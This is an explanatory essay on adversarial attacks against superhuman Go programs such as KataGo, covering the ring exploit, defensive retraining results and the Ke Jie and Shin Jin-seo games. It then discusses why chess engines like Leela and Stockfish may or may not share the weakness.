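Automated searches for errors worked in Go, where players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns from games against itself, as AlphaZero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents an attacker that won over 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, though amateurs can easily beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the whole ring. Human experts have copied the method.

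KataGo's developer added such positions to its training from December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the improved versions and against a program that they had hardened themselves through nine rounds of attack and repair:

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
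| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped. The original attacker stopped winning, and *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that the December 2023 attacker won only 27% of its games when its opponent searched 65,536 positions a move. But an attacker trained with under 5% of the computing power used to train the hardened program still won 81% of its games when that program searched 512 positions a move. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

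The problem apparently persists. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, quotes the eight-time world champion Ke Jie as saying that people can now beat top programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine extra stones. He offered no game records. Ordinary strong play achieves far less. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he had a two-stone head start (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

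### No published attack on a full-strength chess engine

One search of research preprints and one of the wider web found no published adversary trained against a full-strength chess engine. In a Reddit discussion started by xutw21, one of the researchers behind the Go attack wrote that they planned to try a similar attack on Leela. Neither search found any results from this plan.

This is weak evidence that chess engines are safe, because researchers may not have tried, or they may have failed and not published. Leela would be a natural target, because it too learned from games against itself. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause of KataGo's weakness and suspected this kind of training, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same misjudgments. If they are right, Leela could have a similar weakness. Stockfish might have inherited some of it by training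 on Leela's games and scores, but its alpha-beta search is very different from Leela's.

### Why chess may differ from Go

Three hypotheses could explain why chess engines might be harder to exploit than KataGo. Nobody has tested any of them directly.

In chess, unlike Go, a player can make several small mistakes and still draw. Go normally has no draws, so every position is won for one side, and any mistake that changes the result turns a win into a loss. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250112-2036* (2025) records a test that illustrates how common draws are in chess between two nearly identical versions of Stockfish. They played 83,630 pairs of games, with each version taking White once from the same opening. Stockfish's testers choose openings that favour one side, to get more wins. Even so, almost half the games were draws, and one version won both games in only 16 pairs.

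In 37% of the pairs, however, one game was a draw and the other was not. An opening has only one correct result, so at least one game in each of those pairs contained a mistake that changed the result. Stockfish therefore makes such mistakes quite often when the opening leaves little margin. From the normal starting position, most mistakes of that size would probably still leave a draw. But both versions were designed to play well, and neither had been trained to exploit the other's weaknesses. The drawing margin also protects only against small errors. KataGo loses a huge group of stones, and a chess engine that lost its queen in a comparable way would lose the game.

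Another hypothesis is that deep search refutes local tricks, which in chess usually end in a capture or checkmate within a few moves. The consistency tests support this, since Leela's failures became less frequent with more search and Stockfish's mostly disappeared in realistic positions. Some evidence from Go also supports it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the first attack on KataGo tricked it into passing when it should have played on, and stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. But the ring attack still succeeds when KataGo searches tens of thousands of positions per move. Chess engines also make errors that persist despite deep search, especially in fortresses. Search helps most when a mistake is punished within a few moves, so an attacker would do better to look for positions that the evaluation function misjudges at every search depth.

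The last hypothesis is that chess engines are harder to exploit than Go programs because people have spent decades finding and fixing their weaknesses. Players from Levy to today's correspondence specialists have looked for flaws, and programmers have repaired many of them. Go programs overtook the best humans only around 2016, so people had much less time to look for weaknesses while they could still compete.

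But AlphaZero handled closed positions well without any hand-written repairs. Repairs may also fail to generalise. KataGo remained vulnerable to other kinds of ring after training on one, and AlphaZero's training on some fortresses didn't prepare it for a new kind. An attacker trained against Leela could help distinguish between the three explanations. If it won easily against the network alone but not against a long search, that would support the second explanation. If it kept gaining advantages against Leela at full strength but could only draw, that would support the first.
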